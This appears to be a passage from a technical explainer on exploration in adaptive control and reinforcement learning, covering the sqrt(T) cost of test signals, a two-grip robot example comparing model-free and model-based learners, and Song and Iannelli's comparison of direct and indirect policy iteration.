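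The signal adds (1 + b²)v, or 0.0325, to each step's ordinary cost of 1, for a total of 325 over 10,000 steps. The better policy then saves only about 0.7% per step, so it takes about 44,000 further steps to offset the added cost. A controller that will run for only 20,000 steps does better without the signal.

The same trade-off explains the √T. Ignoring constants, a test signal of variance v adds vT to the loss over T steps. It leaves a squared parameter error of 1/(vT), which by the square law adds about 1/v over the same T steps. The sum vT + 1/v is smallest at v = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T.

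### Does a model-free learner escape?

A model-free learner also sees only the results of what it tries. Suppose grips A and B succeed at their original rates of 60% and 80%, and the robot has no model of the parts but keeps an average success rate for each grip. It tries each grip once and from then on uses the one with the higher average. There is a 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% chance that A succeeds and B fails. B's average then stays at zero and A's never falls to zero, so the robot uses A forever.

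Exploration can lead the robot to switch to B. Suppose that after a long run of A, the robot starts using B in every tenth attempt. After ten tries of B, there is an 88% chance that B's average exceeds 60%, and more tries make a switch almost certain. With the one-parameter model, however, the robot stays with A even if it explores at the same rate.

| What the learner assumes | No exploration | B in 10% of attempts | B in 30% of attempts |
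|---|---|---|---|
| The two success rates add up to 100% | can use A forever | keeps preferring A | switches to B |
| The two success rates are unrelated | can use A forever | switches to B | switches to B |

The difference comes from the assumption, not from having a model, as with the straight line in the payoff example. A model with a separate success rate for each grip would lead to the same choices as the averages.

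Exploration also makes the robot fail more often. Once it prefers B, using A in 10% of attempts lowers its success rate from 80% to 78%, and using A in 30% lowers it to 74%. The robot can avoid most of this loss by exploring less over time, but it can't know in advance how much exploration its assumptions require. In the control problem, a model-free policy doesn't avoid the loss from probing, because Liu's lower bounds hold for every policy that acts on past observations.

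### Direct and indirect policy iteration

*The Role of Identification in Data-driven Policy Iteration* (Song and Iannelli, 2024) compares indirect and direct policy iteration in a closed loop, where the controller keeps changing while it collects data. *Policy iteration* alternates between computing the current policy's cost from each state and choosing the action that would be best now if the current policy took over afterwards. The indirect version refits Â and B̂ after each batch of data and computes the costs from them. The direct version estimates what it needs from the recorded states and costs.

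For the indirect version, Song and Iannelli bound the distance from the optimum by the sum of two terms. One shrinks by a constant factor each round, and the other depends on the model's error. If the data are uninformative, the method may stop short of the optimum, but the distance stays bounded. The method converges to the optimum if informative stretches of data keep recurring, even with uninformative ones in between. The guarantee requires that some controller can stabilise each estimated model and that each round starts from a policy that works on that model.

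Overall, the indirect version needed fewer samples and worked better when excitation was poor. One reason may be that it gets more equations from each step. With four states and one input, A and B have 20 entries, and each noise-free step provides four equations, so five informative steps are enough. A direct method that learns the cost of every combination of state and input has 15 coefficients to estimate but gets only one equation per step, so it needs at least 15 steps. When the policy changes, old data can still be used to estimate A and B, but the costs have to be estimated again.

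The model therefore helps by carrying information from one policy to another. The robot's one-parameter model also carried information from one grip to the other, and this trapped the robot because the assumed link between the grips was wrong. Song and Iannelli studied linear systems with linear models, so their comparison doesn't test this danger.
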